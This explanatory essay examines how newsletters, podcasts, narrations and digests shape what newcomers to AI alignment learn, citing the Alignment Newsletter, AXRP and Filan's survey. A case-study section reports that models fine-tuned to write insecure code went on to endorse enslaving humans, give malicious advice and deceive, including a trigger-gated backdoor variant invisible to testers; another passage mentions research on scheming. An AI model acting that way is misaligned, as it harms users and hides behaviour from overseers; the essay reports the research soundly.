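# How newsletters, podcasts and summaries shape which alignment ideas researchers absorb

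## How safety research reaches new researchers

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Some of it consists of arguments about what very capable systems would do, but much of it is experimental. Researchers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in a particular way and then look for behaviour nobody asked for. Many of the field's leading figures were drawn in by writing other than research papers. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article on how the field organizes itself, traces modern alignment to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers credit his writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field.

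Newcomers today have far more sources to choose from. A primary source is the paper, report or forum post in which researchers first set out a result or argument. Secondary media select, summarize, discuss or read aloud primary sources, and include newsletters, podcasts, videos and forum digests. In March 2025, Robertson and Elverlin announced a page on AISafety.com meant partly for newcomers (*Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*). Visitors can filter the page by eight formats (articles, blogs, books, forums, newsletters, podcasts, Twitter accounts and YouTube channels), but it has no category for papers.

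Learning a field from its papers is slow, especially when few people have gone back to explain the older ones well. Research debt is the accumulated effort that newcomers must spend because of those poor explanations. Newsletters, podcasts and summaries can reduce it, but they can also pass on a version of the field that differs from the one in the papers, and someone who has not read the papers will have trouble noticing.

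### Why so little of the work starts in journals

The most obvious reason safety researchers publish outside journals and conferences is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time given how fast the technology moves. Machine learning researchers in general had already moved away from journals. They post preprints, which are papers put on a public server before peer review, and most people have seen the big ones on Twitter by the time of a conference. Alignment researchers who expect human-level AI within two years also don't want to spend months of that time writing.

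Training a leading model takes hardware that universities cannot afford, so a lot of safety research comes out of AI companies, which publish on their own terms. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through drafts and commented mostly on how things would look. The person added that researchers think twice about projects they might not get cleared. This is one anonymous account of one company, but if it is typical, some filtering happens before there is a paper for a newsletter to cover.

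Outside the companies, the reasons are more social. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that non-academic safety researchers who avoided the usual venues tended to tell him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Many of them post instead on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Working on alignment for a living is not enough to join the Alignment Forum. Membership requires "significant trust" from existing members, which an author can earn by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong.

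Transformer's article argues that ideas get too little outside scrutiny when a small, close community funds, writes and reads most of the work. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of the field. Peer review in computer science is in poor shape too, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. But journals and conferences also pick out the papers that deserve a reader's time, and somebody still has to do that. At The Guardrail (2026), a weekly safety digest, editors reviewed 681 papers for one week of February and selected ten.

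A digest is a regular list of new work, usually with a short summary of each item. A curator is the person, group or ranking system that selects the contents of a digest, podcast or front page.

### One paper's route to a newcomer

On 24 February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues released the preprint *Emergent Misalignment*. They had fine-tuned existing language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training them further on a narrow set of examples. The examples taught the models to write code with security holes without disclosing them. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, asserting that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The wider bad behaviour then appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who did not know about it would see nothing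 wrong. The researchers wrote that a full explanation remained an open challenge. The preprint included all of this, and at that stage the researchers alone decided what readers received.

Betley and colleagues also made the first short versions of their paper: a Twitter thread, a project page and, on 25 February, a LessWrong post, which they introduced as the paper's abstract and introduction. Readers' votes on LessWrong help determine how prominently a post appears. Because voting takes little effort and everyone can see the votes, this can lead to an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it and their own evidence stops counting. When readers upvote a post because of its score, their votes give later readers no information about the paper.

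The same day, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the abstract on a personal blog. Willison chose the item but kept the paper's wording. Newsletter writers also choose what to include, but they normally replace the abstract with one or more paragraphs of their own and often add an opinion.

The LessWrong post was also released as a narration, which is a full reading of a primary source by a person or a synthetic voice. It appeared in the forum's "Curated and Popular" podcast feed, where moderators' picks and readers' votes determine which posts are included. The recording, Betley and Evans's *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), contains the whole post except for two footnotes and its only image, which is replaced with an AI's description. But the post covers only the paper's abstract and introduction, so someone who has "listened to the paper" this way hasn't heard the rest.

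A study group held a session on the preprint sixteen days after it appeared. The session page, MAI Alignment's *Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), gives the authors, the date of 12 March and the abstract. In a study group, the organizers choose which papers to cover, as course designers do with a reading list, and participants are at least supposed to open the paper.

In June Daniel Filan interviewed Owain Evans, the paper's last-named author, on AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast. PodcastAI's *AXRP* lists the 134-minute episode as "Owain Evans on LLM Psychology", a wider subject than one paper. An interviewer picks the guest and most of the questions, but the guest can correct a misreading on the spot.

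Formal review came late. Betley and colleagues had a fifteen-minute slot at ICML, a major machine learning conference, on 15 July 2025. Almost eleven months after the preprint, the journal Nature published an extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers and editors had a say at both steps, but by then a newcomer could have met the finding in half a dozen other forms.

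The Nature article led to another summary, in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. The entry, *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026), has a two-sentence summary labelled "AI generated". It attributes the harmful outputs to models "trained on unethical tasks" and doesn't mention code. The result was surprising because the original task was narrow; a model trained broadly in wrongdoing would be expected to do wrong. This is at most a mild case of overgeneralization (stating a finding more broadly than the study supports), because the second sentence does say that the behaviour spread beyond the training.

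### The outlets, and which of them still run

The Alignment Newsletter, the digest closest to the field's own research, has stopped. *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* (Shah, 2019) dates the first issue to 9 April 2018, when it went to Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at CHAI, a Berkeley research centre, and one test recipient. By September 2019, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), eight people were writing summaries, with the option of pay, and new writers had to apply formally. Most issues paired summaries of new work with a separate, signed opinion, and Robert Miles recorded an audio edition. After January 2022, no issues appeared for some months. When the newsletter returned in July, Shah said in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* that he had been busy and "a bit tired of writing it". One more issue followed that month, number 173, and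 it is the last in the archive that Shah keeps on LessWrong.

Import AI is older and still being published. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written it since 2016, according to Newsletter Directory's *Import AI*. *Import AI 476* (Clark, 2026) is dated 12 October 2026, and six more issues have come out since. The newsletter covers AI research in general, with safety as one subject among several, and each item ends with a passage headed "Why this matters". These passages can go beyond the source. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes a test of how well AI can tune software for Huawei's chips, then presents it as an ingredient for Chinese AI systems that build their own successors. The heading makes clear that this is his interpretation.

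The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, has two newsletters that are easy to confuse. The *ML Safety Newsletter* is technical, and its third issue gives its aim as covering empirical safety research in a form "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". It appears irregularly. Reletter's directory entry for it lists 18 issues in about five years, the newest from around February 2026, so it is unclear whether it was still active late that year. The *AI Safety Newsletter* is mostly news and policy for readers with no technical background. It reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026 and comes out roughly every two weeks.

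Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundup is also active, and very long. *AI #197* (2026), published on 3 December, has an estimated reading time of 78 minutes on LessWrong. In *AI #196*, a week earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked readers for being "trusted to curate and bring this information to you", and mentioned also being trusted to direct large sums to good causes. A curator with influence over funding can promote an idea both by covering it and by helping to direct money towards it.

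Among the interview shows, AXRP follows research papers most closely. Filan launched it in December 2020 to interview researchers about their papers, and publishes transcripts. Half the episodes run longer than an hour and 47 minutes, according to Play Podcasts' *AXRP*. In a typical episode, *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025), host and guest discuss the assumptions of a single Google DeepMind paper before its proposals. New episodes still come out, but slowly, and radio.at's *AXRP* lists episode 50 under 2 August 2026. Filan also posts the transcripts on LessWrong, where readers vote on them as they do on other posts, so an interview about a paper can compete for attention with new primary sources. LessWrong's *AXRP* page shows 69 points for an episode on AI control and 14 for one on governance. The 80,000 Hours podcast, from a careers non-profit, covers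 a wider range of topics and often discusses AI safety.

Miles, who reads the Alignment Newsletter's audio edition, also makes explainer videos on YouTube. Explainers tend to be organized around ideas, while digests are organized around papers. The presenter of an explainer chooses the idea, the examples and all of the words.

Forums connect much of this material. LessWrong hosts primary sources and copies of newsletters and transcripts, ranks everything by votes, and sends its most popular posts to a narration service. Forums also host digests such as *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly list of paper highlights. The edition covering January 2026 is on the Alignment Forum.

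### Selection and fidelity

Newsletters, podcasts and summaries can change what a newcomer believes through selection, which is what they cover and leave out, and through fidelity, which is how closely they keep the claims, scope and caveats of their sources. A digest could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it could summarize every item accurately and still give a lopsided picture of the field.

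A full narration keeps the post's original wording, so it shapes what researchers absorb mainly through the choice of which post to narrate. Listeners also lose footnotes, charts and the chance to look back at a number. The podcast edition of the Center for AI Safety newsletter warns that Apple Podcasts and Spotify do not show images in the episode description.

A summarizer chooses which papers to cover and then what to include from each. Shah was unusually open about the second choice. In the last issue, Shah tells readers that a DeepMind paper on Gopher, a large language model, has "tons of evaluations" and that the summary covers only some of them. For the next paper, about how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data, Shah invites readers to skip the quantitative details and go straight to the opinion. Those details give the exact finding. With ten times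 the computation, the new estimate recommends a model 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times as much data, while the earlier estimate had recommended 5.5 times and 1.8 times. Readers who skipped the details would learn that existing models were too large for their data and what Shah thought this meant for the pace of AI progress, but they wouldn't have the numbers needed to check that view. In an earlier issue, Shah summarized a long debate between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, and noted that others had summarized it "with different emphases". Readers of different summaries could come away with different ideas even if none of the summaries contained an error.

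Fidelity is easier to study than selection because anyone can compare a summary with its source. Selection can affect uptake, the later use of an idea by researchers, which shows in their citations, terminology and choice of projects. This effect is hard to measure because we would need to know how much uptake a paper would have had if no curator had picked it, and curators often pick papers that people are already discussing.

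## Three views of what summaries and podcasts do to a field

Shah is one of the few people who have publicly asked what a newsletter does for alignment researchers. Most of the other relevant arguments come from people writing about related topics, such as bad explanations, closed communities or grant money. Together, the arguments support three views. Summaries may help people learn, they may narrow and distort what people read, or they may have little effect of their own because laboratories, funders and mentors have already settled what researchers pay attention to.

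### Summaries help people learn

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compared learning a field to climbing a mountain that earlier researchers have piled up. They see the difficulty of the climb as debt, though people tend to treat it as a rite of passage. In their view, researchers could have made the climb easier by producing outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks, but they usually put a young idea into a paper and move on, so every later reader has to work it out again. Olah and Carter call the effort of making an idea understandable "interpretive labor", and trace research debt to a lack of it.

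Olah and Carter consider a group of N researchers who all want to follow one another's work. Each person explains their own ideas once but has to understand the ideas of N − 1 others. If explaining takes a hours and understanding one colleague takes b hours, each person spends a + b(N − 1) hours, which Olah and Carter write as O(a + bN). Suppose everyone spends ten hours explaining and two hours on each colleague. In a group of 100, each person spends 208 hours. If everyone spent another 20 hours explaining, and this saved each reader half an hour per colleague, the total would fall to 178.5 hours. In a group of ten, the same extra effort would raise the total from 28 hours to 43.5. With these numbers, the extra explaining saves time overall once each explanation has more than 40 readers. Olah's blog posts averaged over 100,000 readers each, far more than this threshold.

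When following everyone takes too much effort, researchers specialize to protect themselves, and the field fragments. If Olah and Carter are right, poor explanation narrows what researchers know even before newsletter writers leave anything out. Eight years later, Oderinwale (2025) made much the same complaint in *Distilling Research at Scale*, that people produce new knowledge faster than they explain it. In alignment, for example, the 681 papers that The Guardrail's editors reviewed for a single week would take a full-time reader about eight months at two hours each.

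In *Call For Distillers* (2022), John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical side of alignment, wrote that many alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at explaining their work. Wentworth had recently needed two months to turn some rough mathematics into a readable post, and still didn't think the explanation was very good. Wentworth called for people to specialize in distillation, which means working out what a result says intuitively and why it is interesting, then communicating that clearly. An independent distiller would pick published work and supply the motivation, new examples and the main intuitive story. Wentworth's example was Robert Miles, whose videos were aimed at a somewhat wider audience than Wentworth had in mind but had still been useful to people in the field.

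Wentworth also wanted distillers who would work alongside one researcher or a small team and regularly write up their thinking. This would capture ideas that summaries of papers miss, because much of what a researcher knows never reaches a paper. Olah and Carter likewise say that some people have a much more developed version of an idea than the one they have shared publicly. An interviewer can ask about these unwritten ideas, while a digest writer has no text to summarize. This may be the best argument for podcasts such as AXRP, where a listener can hear why a researcher chose an approach or what doubts they now have about it.

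Shah had been doing a faster version of the distiller's job since 2018. In the 2019 retrospective, he listed five benefits of the Alignment Newsletter. The most important to him was that technical researchers would learn about subfields other than their own. Newcomers could also build up their knowledge without a mentor, though he had not expected this to be a large benefit and had since become less sure. The other three were a better reputation for the field, a better reputation for himself and CHAI, and some unknown value to readers outside long-term safety and AI policy.

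Shah thought the signed opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. People write papers about ideas they believe are important, so papers tend to be positive, and many are written more to look impressive than to convey facts. A researcher who did not do the work can help readers judge how much it matters. If that is right, someone who reads a summary with a good opinion attached may be better informed than someone who reads only the paper. The summaries also went into a public spreadsheet, which Shah recommended for finding forum posts and other non-academic writing, though he thought Google Scholar was better for academic work.

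Shah had very little evidence that the newsletter was doing any of this. It had 889 subscribers, and he put the number of safety and policy researchers who might have signed up at 100 to 200. Yet apart from one colleague at CHAI, readers commented on the content only about once every three or four weeks. When he drew 25 subscribers at random and tried to identify them, three were students, six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, and five he could not easily find. People in the field thanked him often enough to convince him that they found the newsletter useful, but he thought it "entirely possible" that it was not broadening anyone's reading.

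A harder problem for this view is that Olah and Carter were defending the slow work of refining ideas, not quick summaries. They wrote that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, that nobody can hand the job to less skilled non-experts, and that one person's energy is "spread too thin" to do it for every idea. Shah spent about fifteen hours on each issue, and that time had to cover everything in it. In an hour or two, a good writer can explain what a paper found and whether it seems important. Reworking the idea so that later readers don't struggle with it takes far longer, judging by Wentworth's two months.

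More people took up distillation around the time of Wentworth's post, helped by contests and a training programme. A reviewer on LessWrong later found some of the results great but many "kinda meh", and admitted to flinching at posts with "distillation" in the title. The reviewer thought the quality was uneven because writing up somebody else's idea is a natural way to learn it, so many of the people doing it were not yet skilled. This is a particular problem for newcomers, who are least able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

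### Summaries narrow and distort

Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies AI safety and AI ethics, kept meeting people from the safety community while in graduate school at Berkeley, and they struck her as tightly clustered and not quite mainstream. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a since-disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire, began funding the same circles on a large scale through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she wanted to learn how a closed group keeps reproducing its ideas and why those ideas were suddenly spreading into media and policy.

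In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community, whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups came together through an interest in existential risk, the far future and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Ahmed and colleagues look at how the community sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

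In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that people post research on forums without peer review, and that others build on it very quickly because everything feels urgent. In Ahmed's account, newcomers tend to come from a handful of disciplines, mostly technical ones. They start with some of the same blogs and a few of the same books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which Ahmed calls the community's canon.

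Newsletters and podcasts could make this worse. A newcomer might read a forum post, hear it narrated on a podcast, find the same result in two newsletters and then discuss it in a study group. These would feel like five sources, although only one team had done any research. If the writers of both newsletters also belong to the community, the newcomer may never come across anyone who thinks the question is a bad one.

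Ahmed also worries about money and disclosure. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors took FTX money to get out of teaching for a semester and thought of it as just another grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. She and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest not mentioning a project's links to effective altruism. She argued that with more disclosure, people would start to see "how some of these voices are crowding out others".

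Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture from the outside. That makes their work good evidence that the same ideas circulate through many connected channels. It is much weaker evidence that a newsletter or podcast changes what anybody believes, because a person who reads the canon usually also has friends, a job or a grant in the same circle. The paper's review was also somewhat closed. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue in which it appeared, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. The editors arranged this partly because critical work about power in AI had struggled to get published elsewhere.

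Transformer makes a similar case with more sympathy for the field. Its article points to the lack of outside scrutiny and warns that where funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, people can mistake groupthink for truth and "a select few ideas can come to dominate". It quotes researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field of language and computing, who complain that new safety trainees do not engage with mainstream venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. One would expect this of people whose reading comes mostly from inside the community, whoever selects it for them.

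The article also quotes a 2025 paper about research on scheming, which is when an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it. Its writers see a risk of repeating mistakes that researchers made 50 years ago when they studied language in apes. A small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers that claim to find scheming. These authors already expect very powerful AI soon, so they may be too quick to read bad intentions into what a model does. A newsletter writer who shares their expectations is poorly placed to notice if they make this mistake.

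Transformer is also part of this community. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient Giving also pays for a prominent critique of the field, which suggests that publications funded from inside the community do not always agree with it.

Another argument is that summaries may distort a field by leaving out some of what papers contain. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety claims need stronger evidence than ordinary machine learning results, because researchers have to show that a system will not do something dangerous even when someone is trying to make it. Navaie checked ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed uncertainty or limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit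 or an external attempt to break its main claim.

Ten papers is a tiny sample, and Navaie coded all of them alone. The confidence interval for independent checks runs from zero to 28%. The measure is also harsh, since other teams usually replicate a result after the paper is out, too late for the paper to cite them. But if the pattern holds, it matters a lot for anyone who relies on summaries, because a paper's own caveats are often the only warning a reader gets, and a writer who has to fit the paper into a paragraph may well cut them. Shah began the newsletter to tell researchers what to read, and later tried to tell them enough that they didn't need to read the original. Just over half of his subscribers typically opened an issue, and only 10 to 15% clicked on a link.

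The forum user aog argues in *aog's Shortform* that tight intellectual scenes seem to make new ideas more likely, because members can pursue thoughts that look odd to outsiders but make sense within a shared framework. The post also identifies several such scenes within AI risk. People around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and LessWrong focus on pausing or stopping AI development, while a cluster that includes Redwood Research and Anthropic works on practical safety techniques. If so, the community is less uniform than its critics suggest, and a newcomer's view of the field depends partly on which scene's newsletters they find.

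Some critics of the field's insularity want more summarizing. A reader who commented at Transformer agreed with the article but complained that safety researchers publish technical papers with little explanation for non-experts. Others want more formal review. *An Alignment Journal* announces plans for a journal for the field, with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, among its advisers. Its reviewers could catch errors before newsletter writers spread them. But the journal will run on philanthropic money, and its founders say their funders will influence how it develops, so it may improve the field's rigour more than its breadth.

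### Summaries follow attention created elsewhere

In comments quoted by Transformer, Dan Hendrycks called the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a model compute, "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks did not include newsletters in this explanation, but should know what they can do, having written summaries for the Alignment Newsletter in its first year and now directing the Center for AI Safety, which publishes two newsletters.

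This remark came from an opponent of the research, and people often explain ideas they dislike by pointing to who paid for them. Still, the account is plausible, and people closer to the work have added detail. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," wrote two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, in 2024. They said demand for advisers was pushing some language researchers towards mechanistic interpretability.

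Newcomers who want to do research need supervisors, who are scarce. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Successful applicants have a strong reason to work on what their mentor works on, regardless of what they heard on a podcast. Personal contacts also matter. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on somebody you already know.

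Laboratories have another kind of control because they decide what there is to report. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of the downsides. If that is accurate, even a fair curator would be choosing from a lopsided set of papers.

Shah's retrospective also gives some support to this view. Shah found papers through Twitter, blogs, other newsletters and a tool for sorting preprints, so other people had often noticed an item before he did. He also used the newsletter to argue against what he called the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety. By his account, nearly everyone in the field read him for a year, yet the paradigm still seemed "quite prevalent amongst researchers". Shah took this as a reason not to worry much about spreading a mistaken belief through the whole field. But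 this is one person's impression, and nobody knows how prevalent the paradigm would have been without him.

The newsletter's own growth is harder to interpret. In most weeks it gained between zero and 25 subscribers. It gained 112, increasing its total by 27%, in the week when Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted a list of favourite newsletters. This could be read as the newsletter's audience following attention that began elsewhere, but it also shows that media can amplify attention, since the tweet was itself a recommendation and had a large effect on what people signed up to read.

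Some evidence also counts against the idea that funders lead. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of how research directions in the field begin and grow, compares grants with scientific attention and finds that they almost never arrive together. Interpretability had received only about $1 million in grants but got about 37 times the attention that sum would predict. In governance, funding outpaced publications. These findings count against the part of Hendrycks's explanation about grantmakers, but much less against the part about Anthropic, because a company that pays its own researchers does not need to give them grants.

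Finally, reading may have shaped the ideas of laboratory leaders and funders. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the movement and now criticizes it, told Hendrix that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in human-level AI. Yudkowsky's essays are primary sources rather than summaries, so this example does not show that newsletters matter. But it does suggest that what people read early on can affect a field many years later, when some of them are running laboratories. A study that followed a paper's citations for a year or two would miss this effect.

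### Where the views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on four questions.

| Question | If summaries help | If summaries narrow and distort | If summaries follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do newcomers depend on these media? | Yes, especially people without a mentor, who would otherwise learn less | Yes, and many never go on to the papers or to outside critics | Less than it seems, because supervisors and colleagues decide what they work on |
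| Does coverage cause uptake? | Yes, mainly by reaching researchers in other subfields who can use the work | Yes, even when the work is weak | Very little, because the same papers would have spread anyway |
| Does selection narrow the field? | No, readers hear about more areas than they would find alone | Yes, readers end up with the same few topics and authors | No, the field is as narrow as its jobs and grants make it |
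| Do summaries change claims? | Sometimes, but readers still learn more than they would by skimming the paper | Yes, often by dropping caveats and limits | Perhaps, but people who build on a result get it from the paper or its authors |

Readership figures alone cannot show whether researchers depend on newsletters, because someone may subscribe to five and still take every research idea from a supervisor. It would be more useful to know what readers would have done without the newsletter, and whether those without a mentor rely on it more than those with one.

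The effect of coverage on uptake is hard to measure because curators often pick papers people are already discussing. An experiment could avoid this problem by taking similar papers and choosing at random which ones to cover. If newsletters and podcasts only follow existing interest, researchers should take up the covered and uncovered papers about equally. A clear gap would show that coverage matters, but not whether the extra attention went to work that deserved it.

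Both the optimists and the critics could be right about narrowing. If ten researchers each read only about their own, different subfield, they cover ten subfields between them. If they all then subscribe to a digest that covers five of those subfields, and have less time for other reading, each will know about more of the field than before, as Shah hoped. But the group may stop following the other five, as the critics fear. Surveying them individually about how widely they read would reveal only the improvement. Shah's own digest often left out good work in agent foundations, a mathematical branch of alignment, because he found it hard to understand.

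The dispute over whether summaries change claims is partly about what to compare a summary with. Critics compare it with the paper, and nearly every summary loses something by that standard. Supporters compare it with what a busy person would have taken from the paper in the same ten minutes, which might not be much. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes people in reading groups who skim the readings and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Researchers can measure how often summaries drop a caveat by comparing texts, but they would have to test readers to learn whether the people who opened the paper noticed it.

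## How much newcomers rely on secondary media

By mid-2022 Daniel Filan had been making AXRP, a podcast of interviews about research papers, for a year and a half and wanted to know how useful it was. Filan's survey, which also asked about other resources, remains the most direct evidence of what people in alignment think they get from secondary media. It listed 24 resources, including podcasts, newsletters, books, Robert Miles's videos, courses, and talks and conversations with researchers. Respondents rated the usefulness of each resource they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). They also estimated how likely they were to recommend it to a friend entering the field, and to someone paid to do alignment research. Filan put these estimates on a 0-to-4 scale too, where 0 means a chance of up to 20% and 4 a chance of at least 80%.

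Filan had many other people promote the survey so that respondents would not guess he was behind it and rate AXRP more generously. It drew 139 entries, but only 99 had usable ratings, because an error in the survey ruined the results of anyone who went back and changed a rating.

### Average and total usefulness

A resource's average usefulness is the mean rating from people who had used it. Its total usefulness is that average multiplied by the number of people who had used it. The 80,000 Hours podcast and AXRP both averaged 2.6, but their totals were 167 and 59. Dividing each total by 2.6 gives about 64 listeners for the 80,000 Hours podcast and 23 for AXRP.

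Respondents rated conversations with researchers at conferences 3.1 on average, higher than any podcast, newsletter, book or set of videos. Only about 35 respondents had had such a conversation, so the ratings added up to 107, less than the totals for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (166), talks by researchers (134), Miles's videos (131) and the Alignment Newsletter (117). If these ratings are right, newcomers get more from meeting a researcher than from subscribing to a newsletter, though far more of them can subscribe.

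### Newcomers and paid researchers

Of the people who described themselves, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career and 30 were already paid to do technical alignment research. Filan gave exact figures only for the highest-rated resources in each group, so some entries below are upper limits.

| Resource | Average usefulness to newcomers | Average usefulness to paid researchers | Paid researchers would recommend to newcomers | Paid researchers would recommend to peers |
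|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 or lower |
| Conversations with researchers | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 or lower | 3.7 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 3.2 | 2.5 or lower | 3.7 | 2.4 or lower |
| Robert Miles's videos | 2.7 or lower | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 2.7 | 2.5 or lower | 3.1 | 2.4 or lower |
| Alignment Newsletter | 2.7 or lower | 3.2 | 2.8 or lower | 3.0 |
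| AXRP | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

Paid researchers were quite likely to recommend AXRP to one another, but had only about an even chance of recommending it to a newcomer. Newcomers gave it 2.4 as a recommendation to other newcomers. Filan found this a bit disappointing because he had hoped the show would help orient people in research they had not read much about. Long technical interviews probably work better for listeners who already know why the question matters.

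Conversations and the AI Safety Camp scored at least 3.1 for usefulness in every group. Paid researchers didn't get much from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which BlueDot Impact later ran, but they recommended it to newcomers more strongly than anything else on the list, with a score of 3.7. Newcomers also gave it 3.7. Filan noticed that the two groups largely agreed about what newcomers should use.

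Among newcomers, the 80,000 Hours podcast had the highest total (95), followed by the Alignment Newsletter (76). The newsletter's result counts in its favour because Shah had not expected newcomers to benefit much from it. Among paid researchers, conversations (28) and talks (26) had the highest totals. The optimists can cite the newcomers' totals, while people who think mentors and colleagues matter more than media can cite the paid researchers' totals or the high average for conversations in both groups.

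These comparisons rest on very few people. Dividing totals by averages again gives about eight paid researchers who rated AXRP and at most six who rated the Alignment Newsletter. The gap between 3.3 and 1.9 is still about three times its standard error if we treat the two ratings as independent. Chance in who answered therefore probably doesn't explain that gap, but it could explain most of the smaller differences in the table.

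The respondents also chose to take part, and people who tried alignment and lost interest would rarely have seen the survey. Although Filan hid who was running it, regular AXRP listeners may have been more likely to hear about it. Respondents could rate a resource after spending half an hour on it, which is less than a third of a typical AXRP episode.

A more basic problem for measuring reliance is that Filan was mainly interested in secondary resources. The list had a few primary sources, such as the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the Alignment Forum series *Embedded Agency*, but no entry for research papers in general. *Embedded Agency* was among the top six for total usefulness to people who spent time on alignment problems, but not for newcomers. The survey shows which podcast newcomers preferred, but not whether they also read papers or how much they learned from them.

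Filan's survey is also old. The Alignment Newsletter, which newcomers in the survey ranked second, published its last issue in the month the survey closed, and ChatGPT came out four months later. BlueDot Impact launched its first AI safety course in 2022 with 400 participants and had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026. Most people now entering the field have never received a new issue of the newsletter.

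### Did newsletter readers go on to the papers?

Shah published readership figures for the Alignment Newsletter in 2019 and again in 2021. Subscriptions rose from 889 to 2,443 without a publicity campaign. The open rate fell from just over 50% to about 39%, and the share of subscribers who clicked on a link fell from 10–15% to about 4%.

Shah was not too worried by this. People's interests change, and many stop opening a newsletter without unsubscribing. New subscribers are probably keener, and a publicity drive would have brought in more of them. Each issue also covered fewer items, so it was less likely to include something that interested a given reader. The absolute number of opens per issue had grown from about 450 to about 950.

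Shah's remaining explanation was that the summaries had become better at teaching. Shah distinguished advertisements, which give the problem and results so that readers can decide whether to open the paper, from explanations, which give the key insights so that readers can learn them without opening it. Over time Shah wrote fewer advertisements and more explanations. If clicks fell for this reason, the summaries were replacing the originals, as Shah intended. Someone who thinks summaries distort would see the same drop as a warning, because fewer readers could notice a mistake.

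In 2019, 10–15% of the 889 subscribers, or roughly 90 to 130 people, clicked on something in a typical issue. In 2021, 4% of 2,443 did, or about 100 people. The number of people who went on to an original had hardly changed, while the number who opened the newsletter had doubled. The share of openers who clicked fell from 20–30% to about 10%, so the fall in the open rate cannot account for the whole drop in the click rate.

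Perhaps the same hundred or so people kept following links while most newer readers stopped at the summary. If so, few people gave up reading papers because of the newsletter, and it mostly added readers who knew a paper only from Shah's summary. But the averages would look much the same if many early readers had stopped clicking and new ones had replaced them, and Shah did not publish figures for individual subscribers. Click counts also leave out people who found the paper by searching for its title, had already read it, or read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter.

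In its early days, the newsletter also linked to interesting papers that Shah had no time to summarize. Almost nobody seemed to click on these links, and Shah dropped them. This suggests that without a summary, many readers would have read nothing about a paper. Supporters of summaries prefer to compare reading a summary with that alternative.

A short reader survey in 2021 suggests the same thing. It received 66 responses, including at least one duplicate, and people working in the field were more likely to respond than the typical subscriber. Respondents rated the newsletter on a five-point scale from "Useless" to "This is amazing!"

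| Part of the newsletter | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Long summaries of one topic | 3.88 |

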